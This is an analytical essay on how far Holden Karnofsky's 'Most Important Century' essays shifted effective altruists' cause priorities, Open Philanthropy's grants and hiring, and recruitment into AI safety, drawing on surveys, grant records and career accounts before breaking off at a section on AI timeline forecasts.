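Ratings do not force people to choose between causes. In a supplementary survey from December 2023 to January 2024, about 600 people answered at least some of the questions, including one that asked what share of resources they would give each cause. Elsey and Moss reported these averages:

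| Cause | Average share |
|---|---|
| Global health and development | 29.7% |
| AI risk | 23.2% |
| Farmed animal welfare | 18.7% |
| Existential risks other than AI | 16.0% |
| Wild animal welfare | 5.1% |
| Other causes | 7.3% |

Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Together, AI and the other existential risks got 39%, while global health and animal welfare got more than half. Elsey and Moss estimated that about half of respondents would give global health their largest share, or one tied for largest, and that 37% would do the same for AI. Highly engaged people gave somewhat more to AI, but the overall order was the same.

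In 2019, the leaders had wanted to give longtermist causes 54% of resources. They had also set aside about 20% for building the movement and choosing causes, which the later survey did not offer as an option. Excluding that 20% makes the comparison fairer and raises the leaders' share for longtermist causes to about two-thirds. More than two years after the essays and a year after the release of ChatGPT, the average respondent still gave these causes a much smaller share than the leaders had before either. Part of the difference is because the leaders were a small group, many of whom worked on longtermist causes.

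The leaders had meanwhile moved further towards AI. In 2020, attendees of a similar meeting gave it 28% of their ideal portfolio, or about 36% excluding movement building and research into causes. In August 2023, invitees to another such meeting gave an average of 47% to reducing existential risk from AI. The 2023 question had no separate option for movement building and counted research into causes under a broader option that got 9%, so the two figures are not quite comparable. The groups were also small and had different members, so the 11-point increase is only a rough guide. It suggests that people who already led the movement became more focused on AI during the same years, although they had known Karnofsky's argument for longer than almost anyone.

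### The essays among other events

The essays were one of several things that could have raised AI's rating between 2019 and 2024:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | EA Survey |
| March 2020 | *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord ranks unaligned AI as the largest existential risk of the next century |
| Mid-2020 | Release of GPT-3 |
| 2020 | EA Survey |
| July to September 2021 | The "Most Important Century" essays |
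| February 2022 | Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine; launch of the FTX Future Fund, a large new funder of longtermist projects |
| August 2022 | *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's book on longtermism |
| November to December 2022 | EA Survey; collapse of FTX, and with it the Future Fund, in early November; release of ChatGPT on 30 November |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT |
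| December 2023 to January 2024 | Supplementary survey on dividing resources |
| December 2024 | EA Survey under way |

A person who rated AI higher in late 2022 than in 2020 might have read Karnofsky, Ord or MacAskill, or been offered a job funded by FTX. Only those who answered in the last month of the survey could also have used ChatGPT, which was released on 30 November. Elsey and Moss reported all the 2022 answers together, but comparing those from before and after the release could have given some idea of ChatGPT's immediate effect.

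AI rose steadily in the rankings, no faster between 2020 and 2022 than before, while biosecurity and nuclear security, which the essays did little to promote, rose sharply. If the essays had changed many people's rankings, AI should have risen faster than before and more than other existential risks, because Karnofsky argued for the importance of AI in particular. MacAskill's book and the Future Fund fit the pattern better, since both drew attention to several existential risks at once. The pandemic and the war also fit it better.

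Between 2022 and 2024, AI's rating kept rising while biosecurity's fell. Animal welfare was the only other cause whose rating rose. By then, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made advanced AI a common topic of conversation. The essays may have had a delayed effect if people who read them in 2021 without being very convinced remembered them when they first used ChatGPT. But those people would probably have become more worried about AI in 2023 even without the essays.

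Animal welfare's rating has also risen steadily since 2015, and Karnofsky's series did not cause that rise. AI's rating could therefore have risen over the same period without the series.

If the essays had persuaded many laypeople, or many people who care only about those now alive, less engaged members' views should have moved closer to those of highly engaged members, and high ratings for AI should have depended less on longtermism. In 2022 the gap between the two groups was still wide. Elsey and Moss also found that people who rated AI highly tended to agree that the long-term future matters most, and that most of the future's expected value lies in digital minds or other nonbiological beings. These beliefs were much less closely linked to support for biosecurity and nuclear security. Elsey and Moss first asked about these beliefs that year, so the link with AI ratings may have been even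 stronger before the essays.

Karnofsky's essays discussed digital minds at length, so views on them could be a more specific sign of the essays' influence. In 2022, 27% of respondents agreed with the statement about digital minds and 43% disagreed. Agreement rose slightly by 2024, but without a figure from before 2021, it is impossible to tell whether the essays made the idea more popular.

A steady rise is still compatible with some effect. Interest in AI might have levelled off after 2020 if nobody had written a readable case for it, and the essays could have kept it growing. They could also have caused a burst of enthusiasm in autumn 2021 that faded before anyone measured it. The ratings can rule out a large and lasting jump. But because they do not separate people who had read the series from people who had not, they cannot show whether the essays contributed modestly to a rise that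 was already under way.

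## Did Open Philanthropy's grants and staffing change?

Between 2021 and 2023, Open Philanthropy roughly doubled its staff and annual giving, and Karnofsky stepped down from running it to work on AI safety. Its grants for AI risk also grew, but they had been growing before he published the essays, and global health still received most of the money.

### Grants from 2015 to 2023

Open Philanthropy made its first longtermist grant in 2015, according to a comment under *Historical EA funding data*, a compilation of public grant records. The organisation's annual reviews give a clearer picture from 2020 onwards. They are Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky and Berger's *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Alexander Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* and Open Philanthropy's review of 2023. Much of Open Philanthropy's money went to charities recommended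 by GiveWell, which pay for things like bed nets, vitamin A and deworming.

| Year | Total grants | Allocated to GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over $200 million | $100 million |
| 2021 | over $400 million | $300 million |
| 2022 | over $650 million | $350 million |
| 2023 | over $750 million | about $100 million a year planned |

In 2021, the year of the essays, Open Philanthropy's total giving and its allocation to GiveWell's charities each rose by about $200 million. In 2022, total giving rose by about another $250 million, but GiveWell's charities accounted for only $50 million of that increase, and Berger reported a significant expansion of longtermist grants.

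Open Philanthropy's published grants dated 2022 include about $72 million for AI risk, roughly 11% of the year's total. The largest were $14.5 million for alignment projects using deep learning, $13.3 million for research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on AI trends, and $10.7 million for Redwood Research, an alignment laboratory. Grants for longtermist "community growth", the category that included most of Open Philanthropy's capacity building (work that brings people into a field), also came to about $72 million. They paid for a shared office near Harvard, scholarships and a summer programme for students, organisers of university groups, and advertising for 80,000 Hours.

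Open Philanthropy's $72 million for AI in 2022 was more than double its average for earlier years, but close to what it would have given had its existing trend continued. Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, analysed the 107 AI grants in the database up to 2021. By his figures, they averaged about $31 million a year from 2015 to 2021, in 2020 dollars. He also found that the annual amount had been rising by about $9 million a year. Extending his trend line by one year and adding the inflation he assumed gives about $70 million for 2022.

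I would not rely on that match, because the line is fitted to seven widely scattered points, and chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about 11% of the time. The line also includes 2021, so any grants that the essays prompted that autumn would already have tilted it upwards. Still, I see no sign that AI grants in 2022 broke from the earlier pattern.

### Why single years mislead

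Open Philanthropy records each multi-year grant under a single date. In 2017 it gave OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, $30 million over three years. In 2019 it gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Each grant makes Open Philanthropy's interest in AI appear to surge that year and fall the next. The 2021 total can also mislead, because it includes further support for the Georgetown centre, which Open Philanthropy had backed since 2019, before the essays.

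The records can mislead in other ways. In 2022, a commenter on *Historical EA funding data* calculated that Open Philanthropy had given only $1.8 million to Ai so far that year, about a tenth of what the FTX Future Fund had given. The compiler replied that the downloadable database kept only one label per grant and listed many AI grants under "Longtermism", including a March grant of over $13 million. Open Philanthropy also publishes grants months after making them, so recent totals are usually too low. Amounts also vary between lists. Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, lists $1.63 million for the 2022 class of the Century Fellowship, a programme for people early in their careers, while other records list about $1 million.

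The gaps have since grown. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates Open Philanthropy's 2024 AI safety funding at $63.6 million, but the organisation never publishes some of its grants. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) thought the database might be missing up to half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Coefficient Giving gave around $1 billion in total in 2025, and that its capacity-building team, which now works mostly on AI, gave more than $150 million.

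### Believing the thesis and still buying bed nets

Although Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century, his organisation, Open Philanthropy, spent heavily on malaria because it practises worldview diversification. It divides its budget among different moral outlooks instead of giving everything to the one that seems best.

A longtermist who multiplies a small chance of preventing catastrophe by the number of people who might ever live will get a number far larger than any benefit from bed nets. A funder that compared all its grants this way would stop buying bed nets as soon as it took longtermism seriously. Under worldview diversification, the funder sets aside part of its budget for people who want verifiable benefits within their lifetimes and another part for people who care most about the distant future. Each group looks for the best grants by its own standards.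 This leaves the funder less exposed if one outlook is mistaken, and keeps it from spending heavily on a field after the best opportunities are gone.

Under this arrangement, a funder shifts its budget gradually as its beliefs change. If a funder that gives away $700 million a year became more confident about AI and raised its longtermist share from 30% to 40%, it would move $70 million. That is a very large sum for AI safety, but 60% of the budget would still go to other causes.

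Berger reported that through 2022, about 70% of Open Philanthropy's funding had gone to global health and wellbeing, a portfolio that also includes farm animal welfare and scientific research, and about 30% had gone to longtermist work. The longtermist share was well below the "at least 50 percent" in its 2018 plan, but the plan was about available capital, much of which the donors had not yet given away. Open Philanthropy could therefore reserve half of that capital for longtermist work and still follow the plan while spending it slowly.

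Open Philanthropy had a practical reason to increase longtermist spending slowly. Berger wrote that the number and size of good opportunities had been the main limit on that spending, and Karnofsky had said the same in 2021. While that limit held, greater confidence in Karnofsky's thesis could do little to raise spending.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy made the division between outlooks less clear by renaming its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks", explaining that AI and pandemics could kill many people in the near future. This is close to Karnofsky's point that his argument should matter to people who care only about those now alive. But anyone who expects powerful AI within a few decades could naturally reach the same conclusion, and Open Philanthropy did not cite the essays in explaining the change.

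### Leadership and hiring

In June 2021, weeks before the first essay, Open Philanthropy promoted Berger to co-chief executive. Berger took charge of global health and wellbeing, and Karnofsky kept the longtermist portfolio. Karnofsky said in the announcement that they had been dividing the work this way for some time and that the promotion made the arrangement formal. The promotion left Karnofsky free to concentrate on subjects like AI, but the essays cannot have caused it.

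On 8 March 2023, Karnofsky began a leave of absence to work directly on AI safety. According to a newsletter from Open Philanthropy (2023), he planned to spend three months researching standards that could stop AI companies from deploying dangerous systems. On 27 July, Karnofsky (2023) announced in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* that Berger would run the organisation alone. Karnofsky became its Director of AI Strategy, left in April 2024 and joined Anthropic in 2025.

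Karnofsky's departure is the clearest case of someone at Open Philanthropy acting on the essays' thesis, and he wrote them himself. But since 2018 he, Berger and the two donors had been discussing how Open Philanthropy could run without him, and they had been preparing for his leave for more than a year. His belief in the thesis probably influenced what he chose to do next, but publishing the essays may not have.

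The staff grew quickly in the same period. Karnofsky and Berger reported 27 new full-time employees in their review of 2021, and Berger reported another 38 a year later. By early 2024 there were about 110 employees, more than double the number two years earlier. In 2022 the two chief executives said they were hiring because they planned to double the organisation's grants that year and needed people to make them.

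Much of the expansion was on Berger's side. The new programmes that Open Philanthropy launched or staffed from 2021 to 2023 covered South Asian air quality, foreign aid policy, research on diseases of poor countries, public health policy, innovation policy, and effective altruist groups concerned with global health. None of them was about AI. This is weak evidence about its priorities, because it already had an AI programme, but an organisation that had come to believe that only AI mattered would hardly have branched out in this way.

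Hiring for AI and other catastrophic risks came later. In autumn 2023, Open Philanthropy advertised more than 20 jobs in these areas, and the following spring Berger admitted that it had hired for them too slowly. Karnofsky had worried in 2021 about a shortage of good people to fund, but by 2023 Open Philanthropy also had too few grantmaking staff.

### The donors' losses, FTX and ChatGPT

Open Philanthropy's plans changed most in 2022 and 2023, which its leaders attributed to having less money. Its available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost value. It therefore had to compare its portfolios more directly, and that autumn it decided to reconsider how to divide funds between them. By March 2024 it had recovered about half of the loss.

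Open Philanthropy also roughly doubled the cost-effectiveness it required of its global health grants. Each dollar now had to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone earning $50,000 a year, or about one extra year of healthy life for every $50. It later cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year, the same as in 2020. Falling stock prices explain a good part of this, so changes in how the budget was divided don't by themselves show that Open Philanthropy had adopted Karnofsky's thesis.

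Open Philanthropy became less strict about longtermist grants while FTX's Future Fund was giving money away, because funding seemed plentiful. Berger gives the example of a grant to buy Wytham Abbey, an events venue near Oxford that critics mocked as a castle. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had considered the proposal when FTX was making huge commitments, and that the grant would not have met its later standard. Some of the capacity building of 2022 therefore happened more because of FTX's cryptocurrency fortune than because of any argument about AI.

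When FTX collapsed in November 2022, many projects on AI and pandemics lost their funding. Open Philanthropy invited applications from those affected, and its capacity-building team found strong candidates for grants among them. Open Philanthropy raised its standard for longtermist grants but also concluded that it now had better opportunities to fund. In early 2023 it lifted a pause on new longtermist commitments.

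Berger wrote that the public's interest in AI after ChatGPT's release had surprised Open Philanthropy, but the technology had not, because the organization had been funding work on AI risk since 2015. Open Philanthropy responded by inviting proposals for tests of AI agents and for research on forecasting the effects of language models. Politicians also wanted advice, and several Open Philanthropy grantees were ready to give it.

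The funding review that began in late 2022 ended with a plan to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, provided that enough grants met the higher standard. Berger described the background to this decision as the loss of assets, the collapse of FTX and the surge of interest in AI. In 2023 the expansion was "more about staffing than funding", and grants for catastrophic risks had not yet increased much. Two years after Karnofsky published the essays, Open Philanthropy was still only preparing for a large increase in spending.

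These explanations cover different parts of the change. Prior belief explains why the AI programme existed and much of its early growth. Open Philanthropy was already paying to train young AI researchers before 2021, and its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* page lists a new class every year from 2018 to 2022. The donors' wealth explains the size of the total budget and some of the cuts to global health. The collapse of FTX and the arrival of ChatGPT best explain the timing of the plan to double spending.

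### No grant traced to the essays

None of the four annual reviews attributes a grant or a hire to the essays. Karnofsky and Berger mention the series only among publications and interviews, and describe it as incorporating much of Open Philanthropy's research into one argument. A year earlier, before the series existed, Karnofsky had said the underlying reports on AI timelines were relevant to future funding priorities.

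The essays could plausibly have influenced a few grants. Karnofsky had told Wiblin that better projections of the price of computing might change his mind, and in 2021 and 2022 Open Philanthropy funded MIT's research on trends in AI and computing. In June 2022 it gave about $2 million to Epoch, whose measurements John Crox later used to check Bio Anchors. Open Philanthropy also began inviting applications from students, university organisers and people early in their careers, which could help with the shortage of people that Karnofsky had described. But all of these decisions fit the reports behind the essays just as well as the essays themselves, and the staff who made them had probably read the reports first.

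The lack of a documented link is weak evidence that the essays had no effect. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy had little reason to cite a blog that summarised the organisation's own research, and an annual review would not mention that an essay had made someone more willing to approve a grant. But the lack of a link does count against the stronger claim that the essays redirected the organisation, because its leaders explained their largest changes of plan at length and attributed them to other events.

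The essays may have had more influence on who applied for grants, by drawing some people into work on reducing catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy estimated that the number of grants worth making in this area had been growing by about 50% a year because more people were working on it, although it saw early signs of a slowdown.

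## Did the essays bring people into AI safety?

Karnofsky was unusually well placed to recruit. When the essays came out in 2021, he helped run the field's largest funder and said he had more money than good people to give it to. Most other people who wrote about AI risk had no jobs or grants to offer readers who agreed with them.

The essays were also free and easy to come across. 80,000 Hours released Wiblin's interview with Karnofsky in two parts, and much of the second part is career advice. By 2023 the forum critic had seen people recommend the series as a standard introduction to AI safety. Many people who now work on AI safety have therefore probably read at least one of the essays. It is harder to say whether the essays led them to the field, since people who have already chosen it are also the most likely to spend four hours on arguments about it.

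### What the courses assigned

AI Safety Fundamentals, originally called AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Fundamentals, was one of the main introductory courses in the field. Effective altruists in Cambridge, England, ran it online. Each week for eight weeks, participants did a set of readings and then met for an hour and a half in groups of four to six. *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, which invited applications for the January to March 2022 round, says the previous round had around 150 participants.

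Karnofsky's lay summary of Bio Anchors was the longest of the four core readings for the first week of the 2022 round, taking up 30 of the 80 minutes. It was still a core reading later that year in Ngo's version of the syllabus, *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*. Ngo also mentioned the "Most Important Century" series and PASTA in a note. In the next note, he asked participants not to spend too much of their discussion on timelines, because most of the course did not depend on when AGI would arrive.

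The course assigned only one of Karnofsky's eleven essays, among about 28 core readings over seven weeks. Participants learned Cotra's dates, but they did not have to read about digital people or galactic settlement, or read the closing call to vigilance. The later syllabus included readings on careers in alignment in its last week, so a participant who changed jobs afterwards may have been influenced by those readings or by others in the group rather than by Karnofsky's essay. Anyone who applied for the eight-week course was also already interested in AI safety.

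Other groups borrowed the syllabus, and a resource page that the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) kept for reading-group organisers listed it first. But some organisers changed the readings, and the first week of one adaptation, the *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, has nothing by Karnofsky. MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, put his essay on PASTA at the top of its reading list on strategy. It expected the average participant to have finished AI Safety Fundamentals already, so most of these readers were well on their way into the field before they read the essay.

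The evidence is weaker for the general introductions to effective altruism. The first session of the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introduction to Effective Altruism* includes a different Cold Takes post, about checking claims for oneself, as optional reading. Another reading list includes the fifteen-minute summary of the series as optional reading, between an introduction to longtermism and a talk by Bostrom. Many newcomers skip optional readings, so inclusion on these lists is weak evidence of how many people read the essays.

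The essays also reached some students outside the movement. MIT's *Course Syllabus* for a class on progress requires *This Can't Go On*, along with older pieces on technological change by Samuel Butler and Vernor Vinge. Those students encountered Karnofsky's argument about economic growth as one view among several.

### Five people out of 329

The best direct evidence about careers comes from Open Philanthropy. In 2023 its capacity-building team surveyed people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed fairly likely to, about what had led them to that work. Respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Bergal, a grantmaker on the team, published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026).

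One question asked respondents to name the four influences that had mattered most to their career path. It gave them no list to choose from, and some wrote things like "my partner". Bergal's team then sorted the answers into categories by hand. These are some of them:

| Influence | Respondents who named it (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
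| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Cold Takes | 5 | 1.5% |
| AI Safety Fundamentals (online) | 5 | 1.5% |

Five respondents named Cold Takes, Karnofsky's blog. If the respondents had been a random sample of everyone in and around the field, the 95% confidence interval for the share naming it would be about 0.7% to 3.5%. Even 3.5% would put the blog well behind Yudkowsky's writing and further behind student groups. Some of the five may also have had posts outside the series in mind, since Karnofsky wrote about many other things on the blog.

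Ord is a slightly fairer comparison than Yudkowsky, who had been writing about AI for many years. Bergal says the answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. Ord's *The Precipice* was available for nearly all of that time, and the essays for about half of it. Doubling the essays' five to allow for this gives ten, which is close to Ord's twelve. The numbers are too small for a more precise comparison, but the essays seem to have had roughly as much influence as one well-known book on existential risk. That is a respectable result for a blog, but much less than one would expect if the essays had remade the field.

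### How far to trust the count

Open Philanthropy was evaluating its own grants. Its main finding was that 60% of respondents put a programme or organisation funded by the team among their top four influences. Bergal acknowledges the problems with this. The team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do capacity building, and people who knew who was asking may have thought first of things the funder had paid for. She also published the results to persuade more people to take up capacity building, which gives her a reason to choose favourable results.

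Survey results also depend heavily on who runs the survey. When 80,000 Hours surveyed its users in 2022, 61% named it as the most influential resource for their careers. In Open Philanthropy's survey a year later, only 20% placed it among their top four. People who answer a careers service's survey have usually used that service, just as people reached through student groups have usually belonged to one.

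It is unclear which way this biases the figure for Cold Takes. Someone who read the essays alone and then applied for a job was less likely to be on a student group's contact list, so the survey probably reached too few such people. But Karnofsky had run the organisation that sent out the questions, which may have reminded respondents of his blog.

Open Philanthropy had run a similar survey in 2020. Rose, who worked on it, said it had about a tenth as many respondents as that year's EA Survey but went into much more detail, including questions about their life stories. It also focused on people the team thought had been influenced fairly recently. The survey predates the essays, so it could serve as a baseline. If the essays brought in a new kind of recruit, such as older professionals with no link to a student group, people surveyed in 2023 should describe different routes from those surveyed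 in 2020.

### Influence at second hand

Someone who read Karnofsky because a student group assigned him would probably name the group, so the 82 people who named university groups may include some for whom the essays were decisive. Others may have meant the essays when they wrote "Open Philanthropy". Even if all 14 people in that category did, which is very unlikely, and none of them also named Cold Takes, the total would rise only to 19, or about 6%.

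A limit of four answers also hides weaker influences. In its 2022 survey, 80,000 Hours found that 59% of users said the Centre for Effective Altruism had influenced their career plans, but only 7% said it was the most influential resource. Asking whether Cold Takes had played any part in someone's career would likewise have produced a much higher figure than 1.5%, but that figure would have included people who merely enjoyed reading it.

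The hypothetical calculation below shows how much the indirect route through university groups could add. It starts with the 82 people who named a group, then assumes a share who read an essay there and a share of those readers who would not have entered the field without the essay. The percentages in the first two columns are invented.

| Read an essay through the group | Of those, would not have entered without it | People added to the original 5 | New share of the 329 |
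|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 1 | about 2% |
| 50% | 10% | 4 | about 3% |
| 80% | 25% | 16 | about 6% |

The last row depends on the strong assumptions that four-fifths of these people read Karnofsky through their group and that a quarter of those readers owe their careers to him rather than to the friends they made there. The table may also overcount recruits because it counts as recruits all five people who named Cold Takes, although an influence can be among someone's top four without having changed what they did.

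The online course AI Safety Fundamentals had the essay on its syllabus, but only five respondents named the course. Either few of them came into the field through it, or people seldom mention courses when they explain their careers. If the second explanation is right, the survey also undercounts what people learned from the readings.

The survey leaves out people who entered the field later. A second-year student who read the essays in 2022 might not have started work until 2025. Karnofsky's own advice may have made such delays more common. In the second part of his interview with Wiblin, he told people early in their careers to get very good at something, even outside AI, and to be ready to switch if their skills turned out to be needed. A reader who followed this advice might have spent 2023 managing projects at an ordinary technology company, and a survey of people in the field would have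 missed them. But a commenter on Bergal's post wrote that people often go from first getting involved to doing useful work in less than a year, and recruits that quick had time to appear in the survey.

### How nine people got there

Bergal also asked people whose work she thinks is valuable how they had come to do it, and published nine of their answers. She chose them as illustrations and warns that they are "to some extent cherry-picked". None of the nine mentions the essays. She also lists writers whose work has tended to change people's careers, including Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Bostrom, Ord and the journalist Kelsey Piper, but not Karnofsky. She probably didn't overlook him, since she joined Open Philanthropy in 2021, when he was running it.

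Books and stories do come up in the nine accounts, usually near the beginning. Marius Hobbhahn was handed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He then took degrees in machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety, and in 2023 he founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Gabriel Wu received *The Precipice* when he arrived at Harvard and now works on alignment at OpenAI. Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind, came across effective altruism at 14 through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long fan fiction.

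Most of them describe how other people influenced what they did next. Wu joined seven to ten students who met each week in a dining hall to talk about existential risk, and he says older students kept pushing him to apply for things. Adam Kaufman thinks a conversation in a hot tub at a student retreat probably got him his job at Redwood Research. Nanda expected to go into finance and thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague" until a call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to try it without first being certain. After three internships, he took a job at Anthropic.

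Ryan Kidd's account comes closest to one in which reading the essays was decisive, but the text that persuaded him was *The Precipice*. He was doing a doctorate in physics in Australia when the book convinced him that AI was the most pressing existential risk and that he should work on it straight away. He ranks it second among his influences, after his university's effective altruism group. He ranks Icecone, a 2022 workshop in Berkeley on AI risk, third because it introduced him to leading experts and funders. Karnofsky appears in his account because they met there. Kidd is now a director of MATS.

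Aric Floyd, who presents videos about AI for 80,000 Hours, went to the same workshop and came away fairly sure that he should do something about AI with his life. He was moved partly by how much the organisers had spent on each guest, which he took as a sign that they wanted him in particular. Readers of a free blog get no such sign. Floyd had first come into contact with the movement when he searched online for the most effective charities and found GiveWell, so Karnofsky may have done more to recruit him by co-founding GiveWell in 2007 than by writing the essays in 2021.

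Bergal's explanation is that people often read about AI risk online in a detached way, and that meeting others at their own stage of life makes a career change seem possible. If she is right, the essays could have prepared many people for a decision they later credited to a retreat. But so could any other text on the subject, and several of those do appear in the accounts.

One first-person account from outside Bergal's collection draws on Karnofsky. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, written by a participant in a course in early 2023, predicts that humans will lose their intellectual superiority to AI by the end of the century. It bases this forecast mainly on Bio Anchors and also cites Karnofsky's own estimate. An essay helped shape this participant's belief about timelines, but only after they had signed up for the course.

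### The growth of the field

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. This estimate is based on counts of about 400 people in 2022, including 300 technical researchers, and about 1,100 people in 2025. On the curve that best fits the later count, technical staff grew by about 21% a year. At that rate, the field would have had about 77% more technical staff in 2023 than in 2020.

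The timing of the field's growth does not suggest that the essays brought people into it. Technical research began to grow quickly around 2020, before Karnofsky published the first essay. Work on policy and advocacy sped up around 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. Neither change came in the year after the essays appeared, although the data are too rough to rule out a smaller increase then. The later count gives a single staff figure for each organisation, so it is a poor guide to how many people joined in a given year. It also leaves out people who do relevant research elsewhere, and a researcher at one of the academic centres on the list said that the centre's figure was much too low.

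80,000 Hours attributes some of the growth to public interest that followed the arrival of advanced language models, and much of the rest to deliberate recruitment and training. It does this recruitment and training itself, with funding from Open Philanthropy, so it is not a neutral judge.

If the survey's percentages held for the 400 people working in AI safety in 2022, 1.5% would be six people, and the 6% in the most generous hypothetical would be about 25. Even six people could matter a good deal in a field that small. For example, Hobbhahn founded an organisation that employed about 19 people by 2025.

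### Recruited, hurried or confirmed

Bergal's accounts suggest that "influence" can mean several things. Nanda was probably going into finance, so the people who talked him out of it can fairly claim to have recruited him. Hobbhahn had been preparing for AI safety since 2015. The grant that let him start work in 2022 removed his worries about money, but he already knew what he wanted to do. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants for AI governance, guesses that her friends at Oxford got her to take AI safety seriously about six months sooner than she would have otherwise. Six months is a twentieth of the time left for someone who expects transformative AI within ten years, compared with an eightieth of a forty-year career.

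All three could truthfully name Karnofsky among their top four influences. A survey that records only this cannot distinguish readers who changed course because of him from readers who thought he expressed their existing views well, and the second group may well be more enthusiastic.

Estimates of how many people a programme has recruited tend to depend on a guess about how much it changed their chances of joining the field. BlueDot Impact, which now runs the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, has reached more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours says that nearly 1,000 of them have full-time jobs in AI safety. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an illustration, and the estimate changes in proportion to it. If the whole field has 1,100 people, a count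 of nearly 1,000 would also mean that nearly everyone in AI safety has taken a BlueDot course. More likely, the two counts define a job in AI safety differently.

A course could collect better evidence by asking applicants, before they read anything, what they expect to be doing in five years, then checking what they are doing five years later. It could also randomly assign some discussion groups to read Karnofsky's summary of Bio Anchors and others to read a different text on the same subject. If both sets of participants entered the field at the same rate, his summary would have had no effect beyond that of the other text, though both might have drawn people in. AI Safety Fundamentals ran both before and after his summary was published, so comparing its early and later rounds might provide weaker evidence, but ChatGPT and the collapse of FTX would complicate the comparison.

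The obvious place to look for the effect of the series as a whole is the form on which Karnofsky asked readers for their skills and interests. Someone with access to the answers could find out how many respondents were new to AI safety at the time and how many work in it now, and could then ask the newcomers what they had planned to do before they read the essays.

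## Did readers examine the forecasts or defer to them?

Readers who changed careers because transformative AI might arrive within a few decades had examined the forecasts, taken them from people they trusted, or, like most people, done some of both. Nobody has time to check everything, and it isn't foolish to adopt Cotra's median, since she spent far longer on the question than most of her readers could. Deferring becomes a problem when many people do it and then treat one another's agreement as further evidence. If 500 people give the same date and 490 of them got it from the other ten, there are only ten independent opinions, and fewer if those ten all relied on one report.

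If readers reached a consensus by deferring, we would expect their estimates to bunch together even where the evidence leaves a wide range open, and few of them to have gone back to the sources. Their estimates would also shift when Cotra or Karnofsky announced a new date, but not when evidence came out that neither had mentioned. Bunching alone is weak evidence of deference, because people who study good evidence carefully also end up agreeing.

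### A check on Karnofsky's figures

In June 2022, Vasco Grilo and Simon Holm published *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (red-teaming means attacking an argument to find its weak points). They chose Karnofsky's essay *AI Timelines* partly because they thought he influenced what people believed about timelines and how longtermists ranked causes. The essay's summary table drew on nine detailed pieces of work. Grilo and Holm checked the three that gave probabilities by date, which were the survey of AI researchers, Bio Anchors and the semi-informative priors report.

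Karnofsky had reported his sources' figures faithfully. The largest difference was in the survey of AI researchers, where Grilo and Holm found a 25% chance by 2036 and he had written about 20%. They put Cotra's median at 2050 and he put it at 2055, but a commenter, Peter Wildeford, pointed out that her spreadsheet gives 2053, so both had rounded.

Grilo and Holm then tested whether Karnofsky's own forecast followed from the three sources. They fitted a curve to each source's probabilities for 2036 and 2100 and combined the curves, giving more weight to sources with a narrower spread of dates. Bio Anchors got 65% of the weight, the survey 30% and the semi-informative priors report 5%. The combined forecast was 19% by 2036, about 40% by 2060 and 74% by 2100, compared with Karnofsky's more than 10%, about 50% and about two-thirds. The gap in 2060 is probably an artefact of the method, since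 the curve fitted to Bio Anchors reaches only about 40% that year, even though Cotra's own median is before 2060.

The weights are harder to defend. Davidson's semi-informative priors report has a wide spread because he chose to assume very little, so this method gives almost no weight to the most cautious source. A plain average of the three figures for 2100 is about 56%. Karnofsky's two-thirds lies between that and 74%, but he doesn't explain in his essay how he weighed the sources, which Grilo and Holm asked him to add. Without that explanation, readers can accept or reject his overall figure but can't tell which step they disagree with, so even those willing to check are more likely to defer.

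Grilo and Holm also wanted a clearer definition of transformative AI. Cotra meant AI that could raise world economic growth to 20–30% a year, while the surveyed researchers were predicting machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Karnofsky had said in a footnote that such differences probably made his figures for PASTA too low, but that this was not a major issue. Grilo and Holm thought he should have explained why it was not a major issue.

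They called Karnofsky's forecasts reasonable in light of the reports. They had confirmed that he represented the reports accurately, but had not examined whether the reports were right. They did not analyse the outside reviews either, and only listed the reviewers, who seemed credible to them. Four of the six named reviewers of Bio Anchors were by then working on AI safety or at institutions close to it, such as the Future of Humanity Institute. Six of the nine pieces in Karnofsky's table came from Open Philanthropy, as he had disclosed.

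Still, this was real checking, and it had some effect. After seeing an earlier version, Karnofsky added a footnote saying that nobody had reviewed the report on past AI forecasts, though Grilo and Holm thought he should also have said why. Wildeford in turn noticed that Grilo and Holm had swapped two of Cotra's figures, and they corrected the mistake.

### From 2% to 45%

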